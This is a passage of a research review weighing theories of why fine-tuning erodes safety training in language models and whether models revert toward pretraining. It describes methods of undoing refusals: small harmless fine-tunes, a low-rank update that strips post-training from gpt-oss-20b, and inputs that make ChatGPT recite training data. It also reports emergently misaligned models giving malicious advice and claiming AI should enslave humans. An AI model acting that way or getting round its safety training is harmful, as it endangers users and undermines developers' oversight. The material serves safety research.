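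This argument determines the ratio of the two changes but not which dataset's code gets shorter. The proof treats the new data as statistically independent of the other two datasets, and the formula then appears to give signs opposite to the theorem's. Mixing in unrelated text makes the mixture less like the pretraining corpus, so the code for the corpus gets slightly longer, and the code for the post-training data must then get shorter.

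A small example confirms this. Let k be 10, and let each path in each dataset be either half or one and a half times as common as the average path, independently and with equal probability. A little new data then *shortens* the code for the post-training data by about 0.020 × l nats and lengthens the code for the pretraining data by a tenth as much. The signs in the theorem would be right if the new data resembled the pretraining corpus more than it resembled the post-training data. This may be true of harmful answers copied from the internet, but it doesn't follow from the sizes of the datasets.

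The theorem also leaves the absolute size of both changes open. Ten thousand times a negligible change may still be negligible.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the result with two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, both feel the same force, so the weak spring stretches further than the stiff one. In the analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness of its spring, and the stretch is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset:

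F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD_KL

With k = 10,000, the post-training spring stretches 10,000 times as far as the pretraining spring. The springs illustrate unequal sensitivity well but are a poor analogy for reversion, because a real spring returns to its old length when released, while a model's weights stay where they are when training stops. During further fine-tuning, only the new data moves the weights.

### How well the assumptions fit real training

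The largest gap between the theory and practice is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas developers train on them one after another and usually no longer use the pretraining corpus during further fine-tuning.

In sequential training, the balance between the two datasets no longer holds. If post-training continued until the model fitted the post-training data as closely as possible, the code length for that data would be at its minimum, so a small change to the weights would hardly affect it. The code length for the pretraining data would not be at its minimum, so the same change could affect it more. The pretraining data could therefore be the *more* sensitive of the two at the start of further training. Real post-training stops well short of a perfect fit, so it isn't clear which dataset is more sensitive in practice.

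The theorem also assumes that path probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few paths are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory, but it probably matters less than they think, because the balance argument gives the factor k for any distribution. The independence assumption seems a more serious problem, because post-training responses use ordinary words and facts that are also common in the pretraining corpus, and a new fine-tuning dataset may closely resemble either one.

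*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the data used for safety training with the data used for later fine-tuning. Refusals weakened more when the two were similar, and low similarity reduced a harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. The ratio of dataset sizes can't explain this, because fine-tuning datasets of equal size can differ greatly in how closely they resemble the safety data.

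The theorem also does not show that larger models are more elastic, because k compares amounts of data. In the theory, the number of weights affects only the depth of the tree, which does not appear in the ratio of the two changes. Larger models often have more pretraining data, so k may rise with size in practice, but a developer could lower it again by adding post-training data. Ji and colleagues support the claim about size with experiments, which found faster declines in larger models and after longer pretraining, but they leave the quantitative relationship to future work.

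### Training backward and forward

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two tendencies and test each separately. *Resistance* is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. They reason that if resistance exists, moving a model back toward its starting point should be easier than moving it further away.

The experiment compared how easily a model can be trained forward, toward a later stage of fine-tuning, and backward, toward an earlier one. A base model was fine-tuned on a dataset divided into three equal parts, and a checkpoint was saved after each part. Each checkpoint then generated responses to a set of new prompts. Forward training used a later checkpoint's responses to train an earlier checkpoint, and backward training used an earlier checkpoint's responses to train a later one. The direction with the lower training loss counted as easier.

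The experiment used three base models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B) and three datasets, covering instruction following, truthfulness and safety. It compared three pairs of checkpoints for each combination of model and dataset, and the backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons.

| Model and data | Checkpoints | Backward loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, instructions | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
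| Llama-3 8B, instructions | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama-2 13B, safety | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama-2 7B, truthfulness | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The direction is impressively consistent, even allowing for the checkpoints shared by the three pairs from each run. But the gap ranges from 30% to about 0.1%, and a difference of 0.0002 could easily be noise. A strong general pull toward pretraining should produce larger and steadier gaps.

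The comparison is also flawed because a model's loss on a text depends both on how far the model is from the one that wrote it and on how predictable the text is. Suppose the earlier checkpoint writes text with an inherent unpredictability of 0.15 nats per token, the later one writes text with 0.19, and the divergence between the two models is 0.02 in both directions. The backward loss is then 0.17 and the forward loss 0.21, although neither direction is harder. Subtracting each model's loss on its own text would remove this effect.

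The checkpoints also differ in training history. The later checkpoint has already trained on the data that shaped the earlier one, so training it backward is partly relearning, while training the earlier checkpoint forward uses data that is new to it. Almost any model would relearn old data more easily than it would learn new data, with or without a pull toward pretraining. And since none of the three checkpoints is the base model, the experiment measures a return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pretraining distribution.

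### Training on the opposite

*Rebound* is the tendency of a post-trained model to return quickly to the pretraining distribution. To test for it, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. One task used favorable and unfavorable movie reviews, and a classifier measured how often the fine-tuned model continued a review favorably. The other used safe and unsafe answers to questions, and a separate model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for safety.

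The models with more positive training started with better scores but dropped faster, and after the negative training they scored worse than the models with less positive training. Every model's score fell steeply at first and then leveled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep part as rebound, because the model is still far from its pretraining distribution, and the flat part as resistance, because the model has almost returned to it.

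Training on unfavorable reviews would make a model's output less favorable even if nothing pulled it toward pretraining. Suppose a base model writes favorable continuations half the time and positive training raises this to 90%. Negative examples and a pull toward the base model would both lower the figure, and their effects would differ only below 50%. A decline that stopped at 50% would be some evidence for a pull, while one that continued to 10% would show that the new data was driving it. The leveling off is not conclusive by itself, because any decline must slow when few favorable continuations remain.

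More surprisingly, the models changed places. If training simply moved a single quantity down, a model that started at 90% would eventually reach 80% and then follow the same path as a model that started there. It could catch up with that model but not fall below it. Likewise, a spring moving through thick oil returns faster when stretched further but doesn't overtake one that was stretched less. So neither ordinary overwriting of one quantity nor a simple pull toward pretraining explains the crossing.

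A more likely explanation is that the models learned more than sentiment in the first stage. A model trained on ten thousand favorable reviews also learns how people write about movies, which makes unfavorable reviews easier to learn. In the other task, a model trained on thousands of safe answers also learns how to answer questions, and it can use the same skill to give harmful answers. Researchers could test this by training some models on neutral reviews first and seeing whether they also learn the unfavorable ones faster.

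The results for different amounts of data also fit the theory awkwardly. Ten thousand positive examples make k ten times smaller than 1,000 do, so the larger dataset should have the stiffer spring. The model trained on it did decline faster, but Ji and colleagues attribute this to its greater distance from the pretraining distribution. The spring analogy includes both effects, and because they work in opposite directions, it could have explained a slower decline just as easily.

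These experiments show that a small amount of opposite training can undo a much larger amount of earlier training. But a single sentiment or safety score measures little of the resulting model's behavior.

### A theory without a pull toward pretraining

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) defines an alignment score S as the probability that a model's response is "aligned", which can mean safe, favorable or anything else a judge can check. It then calculates how one training step changes S, starting from the ordinary rule for how fine-tuning changes probabilities.

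In the simplest version, a response is a single token, and training on one token has no direct effect on the scores of the others. Let A be the model's probabilities among its aligned responses, B its probabilities among the rest, p the probabilities in the new training data, and η the learning rate. To a first approximation, one step changes the score by

ΔS = η × S(1 − S) × [(A·p − B·p) + ((1 − S) × ΣBᵢ² − S × ΣAᵢ²)]

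The part with p is the *driving force*. The product A·p measures how much the new data overlaps with the model's aligned responses, and B·p measures how much it overlaps with the model's other responses. New data that looks more like the aligned responses raises the score.

The remaining part is the *rebound force*, which depends only on the model's own distribution. The sum of squares ΣAᵢ² measures how narrow that distribution is. It equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words, and 0.1 if it is equally likely to use any of ten refusals. Suppose S is 0.9 and the model's unsafe responses are spread equally over ten possibilities. The rebound force is then 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89 with one fixed refusal, and 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08 with ten.

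The pretraining distribution appears nowhere in the formula, although the name "rebound" suggests a return to a former state. The force arises because training on an example raises that example's probability and lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have written. If the model would mostly have refused, and the new data contains no refusals, then refusals lose the most probability. If the new data consisted of the model's own responses in their usual proportions, the two effects would cancel exactly and the score would stay the same.

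Pretraining can still matter indirectly, because it helped to form the weights and therefore A and B. But nothing in the formula requires the score to return to the base model's. When the new data favors neither kind of response, the score stops changing when S × ΣAᵢ² equals (1 − S) × ΣBᵢ², and the score at that point need not match the base model's.

Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned states are both easier to reverse than moderate ones. The rebound force alone would have this effect, but the formula multiplies it by S(1 − S), which is close to zero at both extremes. If A and B are equally narrow and the new data favors neither, S falls fastest when it is about 0.79, and about ten times more slowly when it is 0.99. So a model that almost always refuses should revert more slowly at first.

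For multi-token responses, the theory sums a similar expression over every position. A kernel measures how strongly training on one context affects predictions in another. The derivation assumes that the kernel's structure stays roughly stable, which Huang and colleagues consider reasonable for supervised fine-tuning on limited data. They don't know whether this assumption holds at industrial scale, and they have not extended the main result to preference training or reinforcement learning.

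The longer formula may also help explain why safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. The factor S(1 − S) seems a better reason than the one Huang and colleagues give, which is that early tokens have more probable prefixes. S now means the chance of an aligned response given the text so far. Before the first word, S might be 0.5, making the factor 0.25. Once the model has written "I cannot", S might be 0.99 and the factor about 0.01, so changing a later token has little effect on the score.

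### Three tests of the rival theory

The two forces depend on probabilities over every possible response, which nobody can measure directly in a large model. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether models behave roughly as the theory predicts. They used base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3 8B after brief, ordinary instruction training. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already showed signs of safety training.

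They began by training models on 8,192 safe answers and then on 8,192 unsafe ones. They also tested the reversal of bad behavior, using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. For this test, they trained models on wrong or harmful advice and then on good advice. In both cases the models quickly returned to their baseline, however long the initial training had lasted. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment.

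Bad behavior learned in fine-tuning is fragile too. If fine-tuning on bad advice is as easy to reverse as safety training, we don't need to assume that models are especially resistant to safety training. But this result doesn't distinguish the two theories. A pull toward pretraining would also draw a misaligned model back toward its base. And because Huang and colleagues reversed each behavior by training on its opposite, the new data alone could have caused the reversals.

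The next experiment deals with this problem better. It used one set of harmful requests, paired with four kinds of safe response: a single fixed sentence, ten stock refusals, safe answers written by Qwen3 8B, and the same answers rewritten in ten styles, from technical to poetic. Models trained on each kind of response were then fine-tuned either on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions unrelated to safety.

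Models trained on narrower responses lost their safety faster, even when compared at equal levels of safety. This also happened when the new data came from Alpaca, which was not designed to encourage unsafe answers. The narrower sets had also produced lower initial safety scores, as the theory predicts if a stronger rebound force opposes the training.

Variety of wording may not be the only cause. The written answers are longer than the fixed sentence and discuss the particular request, so a model may learn more from them about why a request is harmful. The researchers also appear to have tested safety on the same requests that they trained on, which makes it hard to tell whether a model learned to refuse in general or memorized those requests. They ordered the four sets by how they had constructed them, without measuring how narrow the resulting models were. The experiment is still useful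 in practice because developers can vary their safety data much more easily than they can change the size of a pretraining corpus.

The last experiment tested whether a model that has lost a behavior still carries a trace of it. Huang and colleagues trained a model on one kind of response, then on the opposite kind to undo the change, and chose the checkpoint whose score was closest to the base model's. For safety and sentiment, the two scores had to be within half a percentage point. When they repeated the original training from that checkpoint, the model relearned the behavior faster the longer the first round had lasted. They call this the *rehearsal priming effect*.

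The length of the first round made a difference, so models with equal scores can still differ. To look for a trace of the first round, the researchers measured how well the reversed Gemma-2 2B models predicted its data. The table gives the loss in nats per token, averaged over three runs. Lower loss means better prediction.

| First-round data | Base model | 128 steps, then reversed | 1,024 steps, then reversed |
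|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable movie reviews | 2.990 | 2.882 | 2.863 |
| Unfavorable movie reviews | 3.037 | 2.919 | 2.902 |
| Safe answers | 1.380 | 1.148 | 1.044 |
| Bad advice | 2.326 | 2.164 | 2.143 |

The reversed models never returned to the base model's figure, partly because the opposite data used to reverse them consisted of movie reviews, or of answers to similar questions, and training on any movie review helps a model predict others. A base model trained *only* on the opposite data would show how large this effect is, but the comparison didn't include one.

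The difference between short and long first rounds is smaller, but it is better evidence of a trace. The loss fell by another 0.104 nats for safe answers and by only 0.019 for favorable reviews. The results for bad advice were noisy, and in one of the three runs the model with the longest first round predicted the data worse than the model with the shortest.

This matters for safety testing because a model that was fine-tuned to misbehave and then trained back until it passed every test could still start misbehaving again after a few more steps of training. The same effect can help developers, because safety training that seems to have disappeared may be quick to restore.

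### Curvature in the space of weights

A third kind of theory concerns the path that fine-tuning takes through the space of possible weights. Training on mathematics often weakens refusals, which would be surprising if the updates pointed in random directions. Suppose safety depends on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights. A random update would have only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so the training should be harmless.

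Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that even if the first fine-tuning update avoids the directions that matter for safety, later updates may not. The fine-tuning loss is curved, so the direction of steepest descent changes as the weights move and can turn toward those directions. Under their conditions, the distance moved in those directions grows at least with the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least with t⁴. At a rate of t⁴, doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by about sixteen.

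This is a possible reason for refusals to fail suddenly after seeming stable. The theorem applies only early in training, and Springer and colleagues assume that the curvature of the new task bends the path in this way. They also assume that the model starts out perfectly fitted to its safety training. This is nearly the opposite of Ji and colleagues' starting point, a model in balance between pretraining and post-training data.

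In this account, nothing pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. Further training can move them in any direction out of the region where the model refuses, and they can end up at values they never had during pretraining or post-training. The theory therefore supports the claim that a little further training can undo safety training, but it gives no reason to expect reversion.

### Where the theories disagree

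Elasticity and the theory of Huang and colleagues differ most clearly about where a model ends up after further training. If elasticity pulls a model back toward pretraining, training it on data unrelated to pretraining or alignment should make it more like its base model in general, including on subjects the new data never mentions. On Huang and colleagues' account, the model moves toward the new data and away from its previous behavior, and any resemblance to the base model is incidental.

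The two theories also differ on which properties of the data matter. Under elasticity, what matters is the ratio of pretraining data to post-training data, so a thousand copies of one refusal should last about as long as a thousand different refusals. Huang and colleagues' theory gives weight to variety, and their experiment with four kinds of response favors it on this point. Elasticity better explains Ji and colleagues' finding that the length of pretraining affected the speed of decline. Huang and colleagues' formula has no term for that length, although longer pretraining might produce the same effect by changing the model's distribution or its kernel.

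A complete return to the pretraining distribution would erase the effects of earlier fine-tuning, so a second round of training should take as long as the first. The models in these experiments relearned faster, which is evidence against a complete return. Huang and colleagues accept that faster relearning is compatible with a partial return, and a model could tend to move toward its base while retaining some of what it learned in fine-tuning.

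Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two post-trained models on three sets of 3,000 harmless instructions: those with the largest gradients (which would change the model most), those with mid-range gradients, and a random selection. They then measured the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from the base model and from the original post-trained model.

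| Model and examples | Divergence from base model | Divergence from post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, middle gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, middle gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with the largest gradients left both models closest to their base. They also damaged safety the most, with harmful-compliance rates of 15% to 18%, compared with 5% to 6% for the middle group. The models' closeness to their base is better evidence for reversion than a falling safety score, because it compares whole distributions and the new data was not the opposite of the safety training.

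The main missing measurement is the divergence between each post-trained model and its base before the fine-tuning. If Llama's was 0.7, all three sets moved Llama toward its base, but if it was 0.4, all three moved Llama away, and the set with the largest gradients moved it away the least. In either case, Llama remained much closer to the post-trained model than to its base, so it had not fully reverted.

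The type of training example may also explain part of the result. Many of the examples with the largest gradients were classification tasks and factual questions with very short answers, which conflict with an assistant's tendency to write at length. Training on them makes a model terse, and if the base model is terse on the same prompts, the two models' distributions will move closer together. That would be real movement toward the base model, but the format of the new data could cause it even if the size of the pretraining corpus had no effect.

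To look for a more specific sign of reversion in the weights, Bach and colleagues measured how closely the gradients of these examples aligned with the direction from the post-trained weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the weights that post-training had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for the middle group. In one part of Llama's last layer, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. In the middle layers of both models, the similarity was close to zero. Bach and colleagues describe these results as preliminary support for elasticity, but the differences are so small that the direction back to the pretrained weights can account for little of what separates the harmful examples from the rest.

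## What post-trained models become after further fine-tuning

Companies that adapt a chat model to their own work usually fine-tune it on harmless data, such as customer questions or programming exercises. Researchers have known since 2023 that this fine-tuning can weaken refusals. It is much less clear whether the resulting model behaves like the original base model, like the same assistant without its refusals, or like neither.

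### Refusals lost to harmless data

Qi and colleagues reported the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), before their work on the first few tokens of a refusal. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama-2 7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public collection of everyday instructions with answers. A single pass through Alpaca raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised the rates slightly less, and further passes did not necessarily increase them.

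Safety fell more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds of harmful request, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the safety data may have covered these subjects thinly, or that the pattern may come from the pretraining corpus. Only the second explanation would suggest reversion. Comparing the pattern with the base model's rates for each subject would help decide between them.

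The content of the new data seems to matter more than the act of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model wrote itself. Training on its own answers raised harmful compliance much less, and one pass through its own answers to Dolly's questions lowered it. This fits the theory of Huang and colleagues, in which training a model on its own responses in their usual proportions changes nothing. A general pull toward pretraining should have appeared with both sets of answers.

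Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, but the links they give lead to the base versions. If they used those, the models had little or no safety training to lose. Compliance could still have risen, because a base model that used to continue a harmful request with more requests would have learned from Alpaca to answer questions. The rise in the harmful-compliance rate would then reflect a move *away* from the pretraining distribution.

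The study also shows that small differences in results can be due to chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, harmful-compliance rates in one setup ranged from 73% to 82%.

### A hundred examples

Most of the damage from further fine-tuning can happen very early. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three copies each of the official post-trained versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they gave one copy extra safety training on 256 examples, gave another the same kind of training on about 10,000, and left the third unchanged. They then fine-tuned all the copies on 100 harmless examples.

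| Model and extra safety training | Harmful compliance before (%) | After 100 Alpaca examples (%) | After 100 Dolly examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

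In Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments, models with more alignment training fell faster and ended lower. Here, the models with 10,000 safety examples ended safer than those with 256 in all four comparisons. But the models with 256 examples ended less safe than those with no extra training, also in all four, as rebound would predict. So more safety training doesn't consistently make refusals more or less durable. One possible reason is that 256 examples teach a narrow habit of refusing, which should be fragile according to Huang and colleagues' theory, while 10,000 teach a more varied one. However, each figure averages only two runs, and the smallest gap between the two safety-trained versions is under five points.

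The size of the collapse also depends on the fine-tuning method. The runs in the table used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and the 85.7% figure is for one model trained this way. With low-rank updates, harmful compliance was between 0.1% and 24.5% after training on the same 100 Alpaca examples, and rose to between 9% and 59% after 5,000 examples.

Guo and colleagues compared the loss of refusals with the loss of other things the models had recently learned. They trained copies on science questions or on news articles, then on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's score on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. Their scores for news fell by 6.4 and 1.5 points. These losses are far smaller than the loss of refusals, but the two are hard to compare because a refusal can depend on one word, while a science score depends on many separate facts.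 A slight shift in probability can therefore turn hundreds of refusals into answers.

One result from the same experiments counts against reversion. After fine-tuning all its weights on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%. A model reverting to the pretraining distribution should keep what it learned in pretraining, but this one had either lost much of that knowledge or lost the ability to use it on a test. Its harmful-compliance rate was slightly lower than after 100 examples.

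Refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with an apology, without any training, cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. The signal for refusal words still grew in the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew more.

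The researchers also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next word almost directly from those activations, so copying them nearly amounts to copying the answer. The effect of an apology is also ambiguous, because Qi and colleagues found that base models tend to continue an apology with a refusal too. The result with ten examples would be more informative if the researchers had given the same ten to the base model and found that they were not enough.

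### When refusals return to the base rate

Guo and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the original assistants, not with the base models. To see why that matters, suppose a model can refuse a harmful request, comply with it, or continue the text as a web page might, perhaps with more requests.

| | Refuses (%) | Complies (%) | Continues like a web page (%) | KL divergence from base (nats) |
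|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| After alignment | 95 | 5 | 0 | 2.07 |
| After further fine-tuning | 10 | 90 | 0 | 1.35 |

Further fine-tuning has made the model a more obedient assistant. Its refusal rate has returned exactly to the base model's, but it complies more than four times as often as the base model, and the base model's most common response is still missing.

The divergence fell by about a third, from 2.07 to 1.35 nats, even though no web-style text came back. The base model complies more often than it refuses, so replacing refusals with compliance brings the two distributions closer. A model that never continues like a web page can only refuse or comply, which the base model does in 30% of cases, so its divergence can't go below −ln(0.3), or 1.20 nats. At 1.35, the fine-tuned model is almost as close to the base as such a model can get. A researcher who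 saw only the fall in divergence could easily think the model had reverted a third of the way to the base distribution.

Harmful-compliance rates from real base models don't settle the question either. The base models in Qi and colleagues' study of shallow alignment also answered most harmful requests, so a rate of 75% could come from either kind of model.

### Training a model to continue text again

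The clearest case of a model acting like its base again was deliberate. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 21 billion weights. Less than two weeks later, the researcher Jack Morris published a version that continues text instead of answering (VentureBeat, 2025). Morris had reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small low-rank update might be enough to restore the old behavior.

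Morris reports on the Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-20b-base* that the update consisted of 60,162,048 trained values, or 0.3% of the model. The training text was a sample of about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. When the prompt asks for the capital of France, the new model continues with eight more quiz questions, starting with one about the president of Peru. It continues a friendly greeting as a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. It also writes things that OpenAI's version would refuse to write.

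Twenty thousand web pages are far too few to teach a network English, trivia and the habits of comment sections, so the update must mostly have redirected abilities the network already had. This is good evidence that the ability to write like the web survives post-training. How small the change was depends on how it is measured. At 16 bits each, the update's 60 million values take up about 120 megabytes, roughly 220,000 times the size of the 545-byte program that brought out Olmo3-32B's mathematics. A shorter description of the update may exist, since Morris was not looking for the shortest one.

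A model that acts like a base model can have different weights from the original, because many settings of the weights can produce nearly the same text. Morris told critics that the work recovered the base model's distribution "with some error" but did not recover its weights.

Even the claim about the distribution is hard to check, because OpenAI released only the post-trained model. Training on FineWeb teaches a model to write like FineWeb, whatever its original corpus was. If a third of the original documents were code, for example, the true base model would begin about a third of its documents with code, while Morris's version might begin nearly all of them like web pages. Repeating the conversion on a model with a public base version would show how large the error is. Morris planned to try the method next on post-trained models such as Qwen's.

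The converted model also keeps some of its assistant behavior. When a prompt looks like a dialogue, it sometimes still replies as a polite chatbot. This is weak evidence that the assistant training survives, since Lin and colleagues got similar behavior from true base models with the right prompt. Stronger evidence is that the model can still do reasoning tasks in gpt-oss's own chat format, though with some loss of quality, because a base model would rarely if ever have seen that format. The converted model seems to contain both base-model and assistant behavior, with the form of the prompt determining which one appears.

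Morris trained the model on web text until it wrote web text. The result shows that someone can deliberately undo post-training with fairly little training. It gives no evidence that models revert toward the pretraining distribution when they are fine-tuned on other kinds of data.

### Lapses into training text and the recall of books

Chatbots can revert to continuing text without any change to their weights. Nasr and colleagues found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that unusual inputs could make the model behind ChatGPT stop responding in its conversational style. The resulting output was often nonsense, but a small fraction matched text from the web word for word. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

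They then gave the chat model the beginnings of 1,000 passages that they knew it had memorized. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a less conversational, related OpenAI model completed 75%. The chat model's training had evidently hidden the passages without erasing them.

Nasr and colleagues speculate about a cause. Developers pack many documents into each pretraining example, separated by a marker, and a model learns to ignore everything before the marker. The unusual inputs may put the model in a similar state, so that it "resets" and begins a new document. In LLaMA 7B, some internal activations drifted toward the values they take at the start of a document. But LLaMA 7B didn't recite training data when this happened, so the evidence comes from a model that doesn't show the behavior being explained.

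*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, described two ways to undo alignment that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models. In the 2023 case, at least, the lapse did not persist for the next user, who got the ordinary assistant. This suggests that post-training had changed how the model behaved in conversations but left its behavior much the same in situations the training didn't cover.

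According to *Extracting alignment data in open models*, open models can recite examples from their post-training as well as from pretraining. Reciting training text is therefore not a sure sign of base-like behavior, and researchers need to know where the text came from.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its real base. It measures the share of a copyrighted book's words that Llama-3.1 405B reproduced in copied runs of at least five words, over many attempts. The base model reached 92.0%. The official post-trained version reached between 10.5% and 24.5%, and further fine-tuning on published fiction raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The test books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned the copied passages earlier.

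This is a partial return toward a known base model, in only one behavior. A model that reproduces a novel when asked for an excerpt is still following an instruction. It may have lost only a trained reluctance to copy, much as other models lose their refusals.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on either old novels, which the pretraining corpora almost certainly contained, or machine-written stories. After training on the novels, the models reproduced long passages from another writer's book, but after training on the stories they reproduced very little. The result better fits the idea that models return toward pretraining when the new data resembles their pretraining data. If any further training had this effect, the stories should have led to long passages too.

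### A different character

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that a model can leave its post-trained state without reverting toward the pretraining distribution. Betley and colleagues (2025), who named it, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans.

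A LessWrong post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, interprets emergent misalignment as reversion. On this reading, the fine-tuned model loses the controls on its output, "reverting closer to the original token-predicting LLM". The web contains plenty of cruelty and bigotry, so a model without those controls would sometimes produce them.

In 2025, OpenAI reached a different conclusion, suggesting that narrow training on bad examples strengthens a misaligned persona. It found a pattern of internal activity that the model had learned from text describing bad behavior, and that grew stronger when the misbehavior appeared. Strengthening the pattern directly made a model less aligned, and weakening it made the model more aligned. Further training on correct information pushed the model back toward helpful behavior.

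This fits the view of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic that the Assistant is one of many characters a model learns in pretraining. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious in other ways too. Training a model to do this makes such a character a better explanation of the model's outputs, so the model also picks up the character's other habits.

The new character comes from pretraining, but it is only one of the many characters that the pretraining distribution covers. Suppose a base model writes as a helpful adviser 5% of the time, as a villain 1% of the time and as someone else the rest of the time. A model that always plays the adviser has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, from the base. For a model that always plays the villain, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, so switching from adviser to villain moves the model further from the base.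 A model that plays the villain a fifth of the time and the adviser otherwise is at 2.8 nats, slightly closer than the pure adviser. A small fall in divergence could therefore mean either that the model is reverting to the pretraining distribution or that it has partly switched to another character.

Two of Betley and colleagues' controls favor the persona explanation. Models trained on insecure code behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests, although both had lost some of their safety training. The broad misbehavior also did not appear when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the reason for the request should have made little difference if fine-tuning only weakened the model's inhibitions. The persona explanation would account for the result, because the reason strongly affects what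 kind of character would write the code.

The unfiltered reading could still be partly right, since a model might lose some restraint and shift character at the same time. Harmless questions can help separate the two effects. Suppose the aligned model never answers them maliciously, the base model does so 2% of the time in the same chat format, and the fine-tuned model does so 20% of the time. No blend of the first two models could produce a 20% rate, so something other than a return to the base model's behavior must have added malicious answers.

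### Telling reversion from the loss of one behavior

No single score can establish reversion. The following measurements would help, on a model with a public base version:

1. **Divergence before and after.** Researchers should measure the KL divergence from the base model both before and after the further fine-tuning, on varied prompts unrelated to the new data. Bach and colleagues reported only the figures after it.
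2. **The kinds of response that return.** If the model is reverting, it should begin to answer ordinary chat prompts with forum posts, lists of further questions and other web-style text.
3. **Other trained behaviors.** Holding a conversation, stopping at the end of an answer and asking for missing information should all move toward the base model's rates, while knowledge from pretraining stays intact.
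4. **Overshoot.** A behavior that becomes more common than in both the aligned model and the base model needs another explanation.
5. **Different new data.** A general pull should appear after training on machine-written text or unrelated tasks, and not only after training on web pages and novels.
6. **Relearning.** The fine-tuned model and the base model should get the same safety training. If the fine-tuned model learns to refuse much faster, it has kept something that the base model never had.

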